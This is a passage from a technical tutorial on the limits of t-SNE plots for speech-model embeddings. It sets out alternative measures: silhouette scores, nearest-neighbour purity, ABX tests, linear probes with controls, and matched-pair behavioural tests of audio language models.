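Yang and colleagues found five datasets with clear groups that t-SNE failed to show. They sorted the matrix of neighbour probabilities by group and confirmed that the high values lay mostly within groups. In the plots, three datasets each formed a diamond of many small fragments, one formed a ball, and one formed a tangle. For the three smallest datasets, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two other optimisation methods. These methods usually reached a lower loss, but the main groups still didn't appear. A different visualisation method showed the groups, in layouts with a higher t-SNE loss.

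These datasets had between 58,000 and 11 million points. Kobak and Berens had already warned that standard settings can fragment clusters in datasets with far more than 100,000 points, and a perplexity of 150 covers only about 0.3 per cent of 58,000 points. The failures are therefore weaker evidence about plots of a few hundred or a few thousand clips.

Smaller plots can also fail, sometimes because of a single point. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE plotted them as two clear groups. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

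The 600 clips show how one point can do this. In the version with 100 added to every squared distance, the average of all the embeddings has a squared distance of only about 51 from each clip, while the next nearest clips are at 101. If you insert a point there, it becomes every clip's nearest neighbour. At a perplexity of 30, the neighbour probability of each clip changes as follows:

| Goes to | Before | After |
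|---|---|---|
| The inserted point | – | 57% |
| The clip's own group | 100% | 25% |
| The other group | 0% | 17% |

Without the added 100, the average is at a squared distance of 1.25 from each clip, further away than the other clips in the same group, and inserting a point there has almost no effect. One extra point can therefore affect two datasets' plots quite differently, even if the plots were identical before.

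A clip's embedding is unlikely to match the average exactly by chance, but someone who wants to mark the centre of the plot might add the average embedding to the data before running t-SNE, which would have this effect. Points near the average can also damage the plot. Adding 220 specially constructed points to a collection of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics halved the plot's silhouette score.

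Plots can also lose structure because two dimensions have too little room for it. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, consider points that are all the same distance apart. Their neighbour probabilities are all equal, so a perfect plot would also have to place the dots at equal distances. On a page, more than three dots can all be the same distance apart only if that distance is zero, so the layout with the lowest loss puts every dot on the same spot. Li and Mossel prove a similar result for random points on a sphere with very many dimensions, where nearly all pairs are about equally far apart.

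Li and Mossel ran t-SNE on 1,000 random points from spheres of increasing dimension, with a perplexity of 30, and coloured the dots by one coordinate. Points from a circle formed a curve with two loose ends. For an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, the plot kept most neighbouring colours together. In five dimensions, colours from distant parts of the sphere began to mix, and in 20 they mixed more. The dots did not collapse onto one spot even in 100,000 dimensions. Li and Mossel explain that a low perplexity shrinks the bandwidths until tiny differences in distance matter.

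In another experiment, the researchers kept only points from two opposite caps of the 20-dimensional sphere. t-SNE correctly showed the caps as two separate clusters, but when the researchers coloured the dots by a different coordinate, the colours showed no order within either cluster. Similarly, in a plot of one-voice and two-voice clips, the gap between the two patches might be real even if a clip's position within its patch means nothing.

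This experiment also suggests how the proofs for and against t-SNE can both hold. Arora and his co-authors guarantee only that groups stay apart, not that the plot preserves anything within them. The proofs also concern different layouts. The guarantees cover the layout at the end of early exaggeration, and Li and Mossel's theorem covers the one with the lowest possible loss, but an actual run usually ends at neither.

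### Outliers that the plot hides

A damaged file or a clip in the wrong language may have an embedding far from all the others, but it won't necessarily stand out in the plot. Each clip's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, so t-SNE pulls even the most isolated clip towards its nearest neighbours, however far away they are.

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing its distance from the other points by the diameter of those points. They prove that in a finished t-SNE plot of a large dataset, this ratio can't exceed about 3.3, whatever the data. In their experiments it was rarely above 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them together.

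Outliers are easy to find without a plot. You can list each clip's distance to its nearest neighbour in the original space and listen to the clips with the largest distances.

### The dispute over t-SNE

Biologists have argued about these problems at length, because they routinely use t-SNE and UMAP to plot cells by gene activity. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) measured how much such plots distort the data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original space. On average, fewer than 14 of the 30 matched. They called the plots "counter-productive" for exploring data.

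To illustrate the point, they trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant. They measured how well this plot preserved the distances between cell types and the variation within them, and it did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure only distances, which t-SNE isn't designed to preserve. They added measures of neighbours and groups. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, more than 90 per cent of cells could be classified correctly from their ten nearest neighbours on the page, compared with less than 62 per cent for PCA and the elephant. But fewer than 40 per cent of the neighbours on the page were among the ten nearest in the original space. Kobak and Berens' artificial data had shown the same pattern.

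The cell types in these comparisons came from earlier studies that had identified them by clustering, which could favour methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells whose types they knew, and got the same result. This is a good answer to the elephant example, though they don't address Chari and Pachter's other criticisms.

The reply also reports that silhouette scores were much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original space. Lause and colleagues think this suggests that the original distances are so noisy that a plot may be better if it does not preserve them. Bergam and colleagues regard greater separation in the plot than in the data as exaggeration, although they accept that ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can help filter out noise.

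Which view is right depends on the claim. A plot that ignores the peculiarities of each recording can help show whether recordings fall into distinct types. But if the claim is that a model organises its embeddings mainly by the number of voices, those peculiarities matter, because they show how much of the embedding reflects other things. A plot that hides them makes the number of voices look more important than it is.

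Both sides accept that the plots distort distances, and both advise against using positions on the page for further calculations. Lause and colleagues recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the original space. This fits De Bodt and colleagues' advice to remove the numbers from the axes, and the practice in *J-PLUS*, where the astronomers checked clumps in the plot against catalogues and the original measurements. With speech, you can make a similar check by listening to a sample of clips from each patch.

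Theoretical work hasn't settled whether t-SNE's clusters can be trusted. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) describes the method's properties as poorly understood, and cites both proofs that it finds meaningful clusters and proofs that it exaggerates them.

### Sizes, positions and overlaps

The size of a cluster on the plot is weak evidence of how varied its clips are. Suppose studio recordings and street recordings form two groups that lie very far apart, and the street group is an exact copy of the studio group enlarged ten times. Because t-SNE adapts its bandwidths to the spacing of the clips, they are ten times wider in the street group. Both groups then have the same neighbour probabilities and form patches of the same size on the plot. A larger patch usually contains more clips.

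Chari and Pachter observed the same loss in real data. They picked out small sets of cells that were all close together and others that were all far apart. In a UMAP plot, both kinds were equally scattered. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* also notes that t-SNE and UMAP are known to lose differences in density, exaggerate differences between clusters and show paths that don't exist.

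A group may also lie between two others because a flat plot can't preserve all the distances. Four groups that are equally far apart in the original space can't all be equally far apart on a page. They can form a square, with diagonals 41 per cent longer than its sides, or one group can sit in the middle of the other three. The middle group would then look like an intermediate case, even though in the original space it is no closer to the others than they are to each other. Three groups can be equally far apart on a page, so a row of three is slightly better evidence that the middle group is intermediate, but the starting positions can still produce a row.

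In Lee and colleagues' plot of their voice assistant, one group lies between two others. A reader can check whether this is also true in the original space by comparing the distances between the groups' average embeddings there. If group B lies between A and C, then A and C are further from each other than either is from B, and twice as far if B is exactly halfway.

A plot can also change the order of distances between groups. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by average distance, once in the plot and once in the original space. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.4 or less.

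A plot can show more or less overlap than there is in the original space. Chari and Pachter compared cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb, both in the original space and in UMAP plots. After one kind of preprocessing, the two sets were well mixed in the original space but looked more separate in the plot. After another, some populations were completely unmixed in the original space but looked well mixed in the plot. The researchers found similar distortions with t-SNE in other data. If one-voice and two-voice clips overlap in a t-SNE plot, the model may still separate them, either in directions that have little effect on distances or in ways that the plot doesn't show.

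The table lists the conclusions each feature can support if the recordings rule out the obvious confounds and the feature appears across several initializations and perplexities.

| Feature of the plot | What you may infer | What you can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Tight cluster | The clips are probably nearer to one another than to most other clips | That they are close together in absolute terms, or which shared property groups them |
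| Wide gap | Few clips on one side have near neighbours on the other | How far apart the groups are, or whether the model uses the difference |
| Group between two others | It may resemble both, which is worth testing | That it is an intermediate case |
| Overlap | The property probably has little influence on which clips are nearest neighbours at this layer | That the embeddings don't contain the property |
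| Large or small cluster | It probably contains many or few clips | How varied the clips are |
| No isolated dots | Nothing about outliers | That the collection has no damaged or unusual clips |

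## Measuring separation in the original space

You can measure the embedding vectors before t-SNE reduces their dimensions to find out how strongly a property organises them, or whether they contain it at all. Silhouette scores, nearest neighbours and matched pairs depend on distances, so they are evidence of how strongly the property organises the vectors, while a linear probe is evidence of whether the vectors contain it. Each method is most useful when you apply it to the same clips twice, once for meaning and once for sound.

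### Silhouette scores for both sets of labels

In a crossed design, you can group the clips by request and compute the silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups. You can then group the same clips by voice and compute it again. Both scores should use the full embeddings and the same distance measure as for t-SNE.

Sohn, Dalawella and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Whisper’s Representation Learning of Prosodic Stress Patterns*, compared speech sounds with stress in this way. They used recordings of 36 students saying pairs that share their speech sounds but differ in stress, such as "DIScount" and "disCOUNT", with eight pairs for each of three kinds of stress. They took embeddings from the last decoder layer of several versions of Whisper that earlier work had fine-tuned to label stress. They scored the embeddings once with the clips grouped by pair, so that each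 group shared its speech sounds, and once with the clips grouped by stress pattern.

| Kind of stress | Control model, by sounds | Control model, by stress | Trained on all kinds, by sounds | Trained on all kinds, by stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases ("hotdog", "hot dog") | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.158 | 0.039 |
| Single words ("DIScount", "disCOUNT") | 0.059 | 0.006 | 0.123 | 0.225 |
| Contrasts ("RED cow", "red COW") | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.324 |

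The control model, which had only minimal training, scored at most 0.081 for speech sounds, and stress hardly affected its distances. Training on all three kinds of stress raised every score, and single words and contrasts then scored higher for stress than for sounds.

The researchers also plotted the fully trained model's embeddings with Isomap, a method that tries to preserve distances along the surface on which the data lie. They interpreted the plot of phrases and single words as showing a "purely segmental organization", meaning organisation by speech sounds alone. The same model's silhouette scores fit that interpretation for the phrases but not for the single words, which scored 0.225 when grouped by stress and 0.123 when grouped by sounds.

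These two scores aren't strictly comparable, because there are two stress patterns but eight pairs. The silhouette score uses the distance to the nearest other group. The nearest of seven other groups is usually closer than a single other group would be, so having more groups tends to lower the score. Recomputing each score with shuffled labels shows what to expect by chance for that number of groups.

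A score near zero also doesn't show that a property is absent. *SNAP* (2026) describes a fake-speech detection method that removes the directions in which embeddings differ by speaker. For five new speakers, the silhouette score by speaker fell from 0.026 to −0.002, while the score for real and fake speech rose from 0.118 to 0.181. The rise is good evidence that real and fake speech became better separated, but the fall is weaker evidence that the method removed speaker identity, since the speakers hardly formed groups to begin with.

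### The share of neighbours with the same label

Nearest-neighbour purity is the share of each clip's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same label as the clip:

$$P_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf{1}[\ell_j=\ell_i]$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ clips nearest to clip $i$, $\ell_i$ is the label of clip $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise.

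The score expected by chance depends on group size. When ten people record 20 requests in three phrasings, each clip has 599 possible neighbours. Of these, 59 share its voice and 29 share its request, so the expected scores are 9.8 per cent for voice and 4.8 per cent for request. $k$ should be no larger than the number of possible matches. With $k = 50$, even perfect grouping by request would score only 58 per cent.

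You can make the test for grouping by meaning stricter by counting only neighbours in another voice and another phrasing. Each clip then has 531 possible neighbours, 18 of which contain the same request, so the score expected by chance is 3.4 per cent. A much higher score would show that the embeddings group paraphrases across speakers, though you would still have to check that the paraphrases don't share too many words or sounds.

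Like t-SNE, purity does not reflect how much closer the neighbours are than other points. In the earlier example, adding a constant to every squared distance lowered the silhouette score from 0.50 to 0.0015 but left purity at 100 per cent. Reporting both purity and the silhouette score is therefore best.

The space in which neighbours are found also matters. *VocSim* (2025), a benchmark for audio embeddings, includes a related purity score for clusters found after a UMAP projection to two dimensions, so any distortion from the projection affects the score.

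### Matched pairs and ABX tests

The ratio that Jo and colleagues used to compare a change of speaker with a change of words is one way to measure matched pairs. They also calculated a second ratio:

$$r' = \frac{\bar d(\text{same words, different speakers})}{\bar d(\text{different words, different speakers})}$$

If $r'$ is 1, two people's recordings are no closer together when they say the same words than when they say different words. $r'$ was below 1 for every encoder at every stage, so recordings of the same words were closer together.

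Averages can hide a lot of variation between pairs. An ABX test instead counts how often a comparison comes out as expected. It takes three recordings and checks whether $x$ lies closer to $a$ than to $b$:

$$D = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(a,b,x)\in C}\left(\mathbf{1}[d(a,x)<d(b,x)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[d(a,x)=d(b,x)]\right)$$

$C$ is the set of all suitable triples, and chance gives 0.5. Researchers often report the error rate, $1-D$. With the crossed design, you can build three useful tests:

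| Question | $x$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do words matter within one voice? | Anna, "Turn off the light" | Anna, the same words again | Anna, "Play some jazz" |
| Do words matter across voices? | Ben, "Turn off the light" | Anna, "Turn off the light" | Anna, "Play some jazz" |
| Do words outweigh the voice? | Anna, "Turn off the light" | Ben, "Turn off the light" | Anna, "Play some jazz" |

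A model can pass the test across voices but fail the test that sets words against voice. The first test compares Ben's recording with two of Anna's, so the change of voice affects both distances. The second compares Anna's recording with one of Ben's and another of her own, so the change of voice affects only the distance to Ben's. Tsai and colleagues used the second form to set emotion against words.

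Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025) present *fastabx*, software that builds such tests from a table of labels. It can also align two sequences of vectors before comparing them, so you don't have to reduce each recording to one vector. The paper compares how well each layer of the speech encoders HuBERT and WavLM distinguishes speech sounds and speakers. Training the encoders further to ignore the speaker made speakers harder to tell apart by distance.

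How you extract the vectors can matter too. Choi and colleagues found that when they ran whole sentences through an encoder and then cut out the vectors for single words, all the words looked similar. The differences were clearer when they cut out each word's audio before encoding it, probably because the encoder mixes each word with its surroundings. An ABX score near 0.5 therefore shows that a property has little effect on these distances, but the embeddings may still encode it.

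### Linear probes on new speakers and new sentences

A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the embedding. For two classes, it computes

$$z = w^\top \bar h + b$$

and predicts one class if $z$ is positive and the other if it is negative. During training, it can give a large weight to a direction that barely affects distances.

You should test the probe on speakers and sentences it wasn't trained on. With the 600 clips, you could train a probe to identify the request using the 320 clips from eight speakers and two phrasings of each request, then test it on the 40 clips of the other two speakers saying the third phrasing. The remaining 240 clips share either a speaker or a phrasing with the training set, so you would leave them out of that round. Rotating through five pairs of speakers and three phrasings takes 15 rounds and tests each clip once. If the probe instead predicts whether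 a request is harmful or harmless, you can also hold out whole requests.

Koduru and colleagues tested their speaking-style probes on each speaker in turn, after training them on the others. Their dataset has the same sentences in different styles, so recognising a sentence should not reveal the style. But it has only four speakers, so the results may not hold for very different voices.

### An example with invented numbers

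The following example is invented. Ten people each record "Turn on the light" 30 times and "Turn off the light" 30 times. The embeddings have three parts:

- Ten numbers identify the speaker and place any two speakers 40 units apart.
- Another ten numbers vary from take to take, each with a standard deviation of 3.
- One number is about 0 for "on" and about 1 for "off", with a standard deviation of 0.1.

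Two recordings of the same speaker are about 13 units apart on average, while two of different speakers are about 42 apart. Changing the word from "on" to "off" makes almost no difference to either distance. A t-SNE plot should show ten separate clusters, one for each speaker, with "on" and "off" mixed inside each.

| Measurement | Labels: speaker | Labels: words |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.69 | 0.00 |
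| Nearest neighbour has the same label | 100% | About 50% |
| ABX test, with the other property held constant | 100% | About 50% |
| Linear probe | 100% | Almost 100% |

The probe for words can use the last number alone, regardless of speaker or take. "On" and "off" are ten standard deviations apart in that number, so the probe should also work for a new speaker. The embeddings contain the words but are organised mainly by speaker, and the difference between "on" and "off" accounts for only about 0.03 per cent of the variance.

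You might conclude from the plot alone that the model had discarded the words, or from the probe's score alone that they were a major part of how the model organises recordings. The score shows only that the probe can distinguish two sentences, and you would need paraphrases to test for meaning.

Poli and colleagues concluded from a plot that speaker information is "not directly extractable" from SpidR's embeddings. An ABX test for speakers would have checked this claim. In *fastabx*, "directly extractable" describes what an ABX test measures.

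*TVTSyn* (2026), which presents a system for changing or anonymising voices, also judges speaker information by eye. At four points in the network, it plots embeddings meant to hold the content of speech. The speakers' clusters become looser from plot to plot, and the paper concludes that the last two stages "substantially reduce speaker leakage". Looser clusters don't show how much speaker information remains. Training a speaker probe at each stage would measure this more directly, which matters if the aim is anonymity.

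### When a probe fails

Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, tested how well probes could recover acoustic properties from CLAP, a model that learns to match recordings with written descriptions. They altered one property of each clip at a time, for example by adding reverberation or changing the loudness. Their speech collection had 110 speakers, with different speakers in the training and test sets.

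They measured success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average.

| Property | Linear probe | Best nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Reverberation time | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Brightness (spectral centroid) in hertz | Below −1 | 0.89 |
| Spectral centroid in semitones | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The linear probe completely failed to recover the spectral centroid in hertz, a measure of brightness, but the nonlinear probes recovered it well. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that information is absent. The researchers conclude that brightness follows a curved surface in the embedding space, which a linear probe can't capture.

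Curvature may play a part, but it can't easily explain such a low score. A linear probe can always predict the average by setting its weights to zero. With about 35,000 training clips and only 513 numbers to learn, it shouldn't do much worse than the average on new speakers. The training procedure is a more likely cause, since it changes the weights in small steps and values in hertz are large. The probe avoided such extreme failure only on the two largest of the study's five collections, where the same number of passes through the data allows more steps. Before interpreting a failed probe, it helps to check that it at least matches the average.

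A more convincing case of missing information in the study is loudness, which neither linear nor nonlinear probes could recover from wav2vec 2.0, WavLM-Large or the music model MERT. All three models normalise the signal in a way that removes its overall level. Differences in overall level therefore can't explain clusters in a plot of WavLM-Large embeddings, but they could explain clusters in a plot of Whisper embeddings, from which a linear probe recovered loudness with an $R^2$ of 0.97.

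A nonlinear probe is a reasonable check, though it often changes little. Koduru and colleagues tried nonlinear probes at 19 layers and found them on average one percentage point less accurate than the linear ones.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

With 600 clips and 4,096 numbers in each embedding, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on its training data, including random ones. Its score on held-out clips is more informative, but you still need to compare it with the score expected by chance.

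A permutation test shuffles the labels, repeats the whole measurement and records the score. If you do this $B$ times and $m$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+m}{1+B}$$

A permutation test works for silhouette scores, purity and ABX tests as well as probes. With 999 shuffles of the labels, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. A small p-value means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the separation, but the separation may still be tiny.

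How you shuffle the labels also matters. Suppose 80 per cent of Anna's clips are harmful requests and 80 per cent of Ben's are harmless, with equal numbers of clips from each. A probe can then get 80 per cent right by recognising only their voices. If you shuffle the labels across all the clips, the score drops to about 50 per cent, so the probe appears to detect harm. If you shuffle Anna's labels among her clips and Ben's among his, the voices still predict the labels and the score stays at about 80 per cent, which shows that the probe may have learned nothing about harm.

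*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of text models, uses a control of this kind. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a probe can't beat the control by detecting position. All 50 main probes beat their controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences, which keeps related steps together. For speech, clips from the same recording that share a label should likewise stay together.

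Control tasks test how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word in a text. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

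| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear and nonlinear probes identified parts of speech equally well, but the nonlinear probe was much better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the embeddings represent parts of speech.

For the 600 spoken requests, you could randomly label each of the 60 phrasings "red" or "blue", using the same label for every speaker. If the probe can learn to predict these labels for new speakers, it can recognise individual phrasings. A high score for telling harmful requests from harmless ones could then also come from memorised phrasings. Testing on phrasings left out of training prevents this, because the probe can't memorise the label of a phrasing it hasn't seen.

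Researchers disagree about how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks have little in common with real language, because the best solution to one is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the embeddings came from a randomly initialised model. Selectivity can therefore be low because the embeddings identify words well, not only because the probe memorises well. For speech, testing on new sentences avoids much of this problem.

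Silhouette scores need the same care if you first use the labels to project the embeddings. Sauter and colleagues did this to compare grouping by sound with grouping by meaning, using one speaker's recordings of single words. They chose 81 words in 14 groups whose words sounded alike but differed in meaning, and 117 words in nine groups, such as vegetables and emotions, whose words had related meanings but sounded different. They then used linear discriminant analysis to find the eight directions that best separated each set of groups.

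A version of wav2vec 2.0 with further training on images and spoken captions separated words by meaning less well than the original, although one might expect pictures to help a model learn meanings. The silhouette scores for meaning at each model's best layer fell from 0.50 to 0.21 for concrete words and from 0.54 to 0.14 for abstract ones. The scores for sound fell less, from 0.33 to 0.27 for concrete words and from 0.29 to 0.18 for abstract ones.

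The embeddings have 768 dimensions, more than the number of words in either set, so a linear projection could separate almost any grouping of those words. The researchers checked that the results were stable by leaving out one group at a time, but they describe no test on new words, so some of the separation may come from fitting the projection. Fitting alone doesn't explain why one model scored so much lower than the other, since both had the same treatment. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) uses a safer procedure, fitting the projection on some speakers and computing the silhouette score on others.

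### Before and after the projector

Probes before and after a projector can show what it changes. Rahul and colleagues point out that if you probe only the language model, you can't tell whether a change happened there or in the audio front end.

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues trained probes to identify speech sounds and words before and after the projectors of three models. They also used a rank correlation to measure how well cosine similarities between spoken sentences agreed with human ratings of similarity in meaning.

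| Model | Speech sounds | Words | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 84.3% → 74.2% | 78.3% → 69.7% | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| SALMONN | 84.3% → 69.7% | 52.9% → 38.8% | 0.47 → 0.63 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.8% → 32.4% | 12.3% → 32.3% | 0.21 → 0.54 |

In Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, the probes identified words less accurately after the projector, while distances between sentences reflected meaning better. A plot made after SALMONN's projector might therefore look more organised by meaning even though individual words are harder to recover. SALMONN's drop in word accuracy probably comes partly from its long time step, which mixes several speech sounds into each vector.

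Koduru and colleagues found that probes could still identify speaking style with about 81 per cent accuracy after the projector of Qwen2.5-Omni, and with 74 per cent accuracy at the last layer of the language model. In Chroma, accuracy dropped from 85 per cent in the audio encoder to about 58 per cent at the entry to a later component, then rose to 80 per cent within that component. The probe at the entry may have missed information because averaging over time had blurred it, so a low score at one layer doesn't prove that the model has lost the information.

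Studies disagree about how much acoustic information reaches the last layers. Jo and colleagues found that their projectors made many acoustic properties easier for probes to recover, and that most of the gain lasted through the language model. They trained the projectors on emotion recognition and sound captioning as well as transcription, which may have helped. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports that probe accuracy for accent, pitch and several other properties fell between layers 10 and 25 of Gemma 4 12B and between layers 2 and 11 of Qwen2.5-Omni's language model. The best probes were still more accurate than the models' own answers.

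*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the type of recording. When people read neutral sentences, so that only their voices revealed pain, probes detected it best in the first blocks of the audio encoder, and accuracy then declined steadily through the language model. When people spoke their pain ratings aloud, accuracy rose almost to its maximum within the encoder and stayed there. In a late-layer plot coloured by pain, the spoken ratings could therefore separate clearly while the neutral sentences remain mixed.

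## Testing what the model does with the distinction

A probe can pick up a distinction that the rest of the model never uses, and neither a probe nor a t-SNE plot measures the model's output. Finding out whether a voice assistant responds differently to two people than to one requires comparing its replies.

### Readable information and used information

Let $\delta$ be the shift in an embedding when a second voice replaces the first. Suppose, for simplicity, that the later layers turn the embedding $h$ into a single score $v^\top h$, which decides how the assistant replies. The plot, the probe and the reply then depend on different things:

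| Observation | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The t-SNE plot separates the clips | The length of $\delta$ compared with the other differences between clips |
| A linear probe succeeds | Whether $\delta$ stands out from the other variation in at least one direction |
| The reply changes | The size of $v^\top\delta$ |

In the invented example with "on" and "off", a single number distinguished the two words. If $v$ gives that number no weight, the reply is the same for both words, even though a probe can tell them apart almost perfectly. A large weight can make the number determine every reply, while the plot still groups the inputs only by speaker. The later layers of a real model aren't linear, but the plot, the probe and the replies can still lead to different conclusions in the same way.

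Researchers first noticed this problem in text models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites later work by Elazar and others, in which a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the task depended on the probed information. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) found that a contrast between two kinds of request was almost perfectly readable at an early layer of an audio language model, where it had little effect on the output.

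The speaking-style results from Koduru and colleagues show that probes can mislead when you compare models. At the last layer of the language model, the probe was slightly more accurate for Qwen2-Audio than for Qwen2.5-Omni, yet Qwen2.5-Omni described the speaker's tone correctly more than twice as often. The researchers attribute this to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to produce speech as well as text. That is plausible, but the models also have different projectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

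### Comparing outputs for matched pairs

A behavioural test changes one property of a recording, holds the rest fixed and compares the model's outputs. For example, it could compare the outputs for the pasta exchange spoken in one voice and in two. The Janus-Test for voice assistants uses pairs of this kind.

It helps to score whole pairs. Suppose you ask an assistant how many people spoke in 100 exchanges, each recorded in both versions. If it always answers "one", it gets half of the 200 recordings right but never both versions of an exchange. If it ignores the voices and answers "two" at random with probability $p$, it gets both right with probability

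$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac14$$

A pair score clearly above 25 per cent therefore shows that something about the recordings affects the answers.

With open-ended replies, you also need to know how much the output varies by chance. If the replies differ in 30 of 100 pairs, but running the same recording twice produces different replies 25 times in 100, changing the voice accounts for little of the variation. The overall refusal rate can also stay the same when individual replies change, for example if a new accent turns 20 refusals into answers and 20 answers into refusals.

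Koduru and colleagues measured whether the answers changed systematically with the speaking style. They used normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two labels are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

| Measure | Qwen2-Audio | Chroma | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences given the same tone in all seven styles | 30.5% | 19.9% | 0.6% |
| Link between answer and style | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.374 |
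| Link between answer and sentence | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.140 |

Qwen2-Audio's answers varied between styles for about 70 per cent of sentences, but which answer it gave had almost no link to the style. To show that a model uses the distinction, its output therefore has to change consistently with the style.

The links to the sentence are harder to interpret because having many more sentences than styles inflates them. To check this, the researchers sorted the sentences into seven groups by their words. The sentence's share of the two links fell from 98 to 79 per cent for Qwen2-Audio, from 84 to 32 for Chroma and from 27 to 2 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The order of the models stayed the same, but whether Chroma seems to be driven mainly by words depends on whether the sentences are grouped.

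Accuracy can also understate how much a model responds to the voice. When Qwen2.5-Omni received a weather forecast in a sad voice, it described the tone as "sleepy", which counts as an error. But it described the same forecast as "whispering" or "happy" when the delivery changed, so the voice affected its answer.

Holding the words fixed can make a test easier or harder. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) tests models on comparing two clips with the same or different transcripts. For speaking style, all the models did much better when the transcripts matched. For emphasis on a particular word, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 43.5 per cent with matching transcripts and 56.4 per cent with different ones, perhaps because the rhythm of different sentences provides extra cues. Human judgements stayed stable. A weak result on same-word pairs may therefore mean that the remaining difference is too subtle for the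 model, which might still detect the same property in ordinary speech.

A test without matched pairs needs at least a baseline without audio. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) tested eight audio language models on three benchmarks and found that they kept 60 to 72 per cent of their accuracy when they received no audio. A model that scores 70 per cent on such a benchmark might get 42 to 50 per cent from the written questions alone.

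### Explaining a changed or unchanged output

A matched pair doesn't show why the output changed. If an assistant responds differently to a whispered request, it may have recognised the whisper or misheard a word. You can check by asking it to transcribe both versions. The confounds from the design stage can also affect the output. For example, an audible join could change a reply, just as it could separate two groups in a plot.

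An unchanged output is harder to interpret. The model may not have detected the cue, or it may have detected it without using it. The cue may also be irrelevant to the request, as when a child and an adult both ask for the capital of France. Testing requests for which the cue should matter, and asking the model about the cue directly, helps distinguish these cases.

Another approach is to remind the model to pay attention to the voice. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Omni on spoken requests that call for more caution because of how they sound, such as a child asking about using a kitchen knife. The model took the cue into account in 14.6 per cent of cases. A short instruction to attend to the voice and other sounds as well as the words raised this to 29.0 per cent, so the model must have been able to detect the cue in some of the cases where it had made no difference.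 But a reminder could also make a model more cautious with everyone, so the adult version of each request should be tested with the reminder too.

In *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), an assistant helps a user choose between 11 options, such as flights. The user doesn't state every preference at the start. If an option fails to meet one, the user may say only "That could work...", in a hesitant voice. A good assistant would ask what was wrong. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-Omni could tell from the audio whether the user was satisfied 85 per cent of the time. But it barely used this information to find the best option:

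| Information available to Qwen2.5-Omni | Chose the best option |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.8% |
| Transcript and audio | 15.4% |
| Transcript and its own written judgement of whether the user was satisfied | 42.5% |
| Transcript and the correct judgement in writing | 44.0% |

The model could evidently detect the hesitation, so a failure to hear it can't explain most of the poor performance in the second row. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement in the third row has more than one possible cause. The model had to judge satisfaction first, and it then had that judgement in writing. Part of the benefit may also come from any hint to keep asking, even an inaccurate one. In a smaller test with five text models, labelling every user response "unresolved" raised success from 34.8 to 53.3 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent for correct labels.

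### Emotional words against emotional tone

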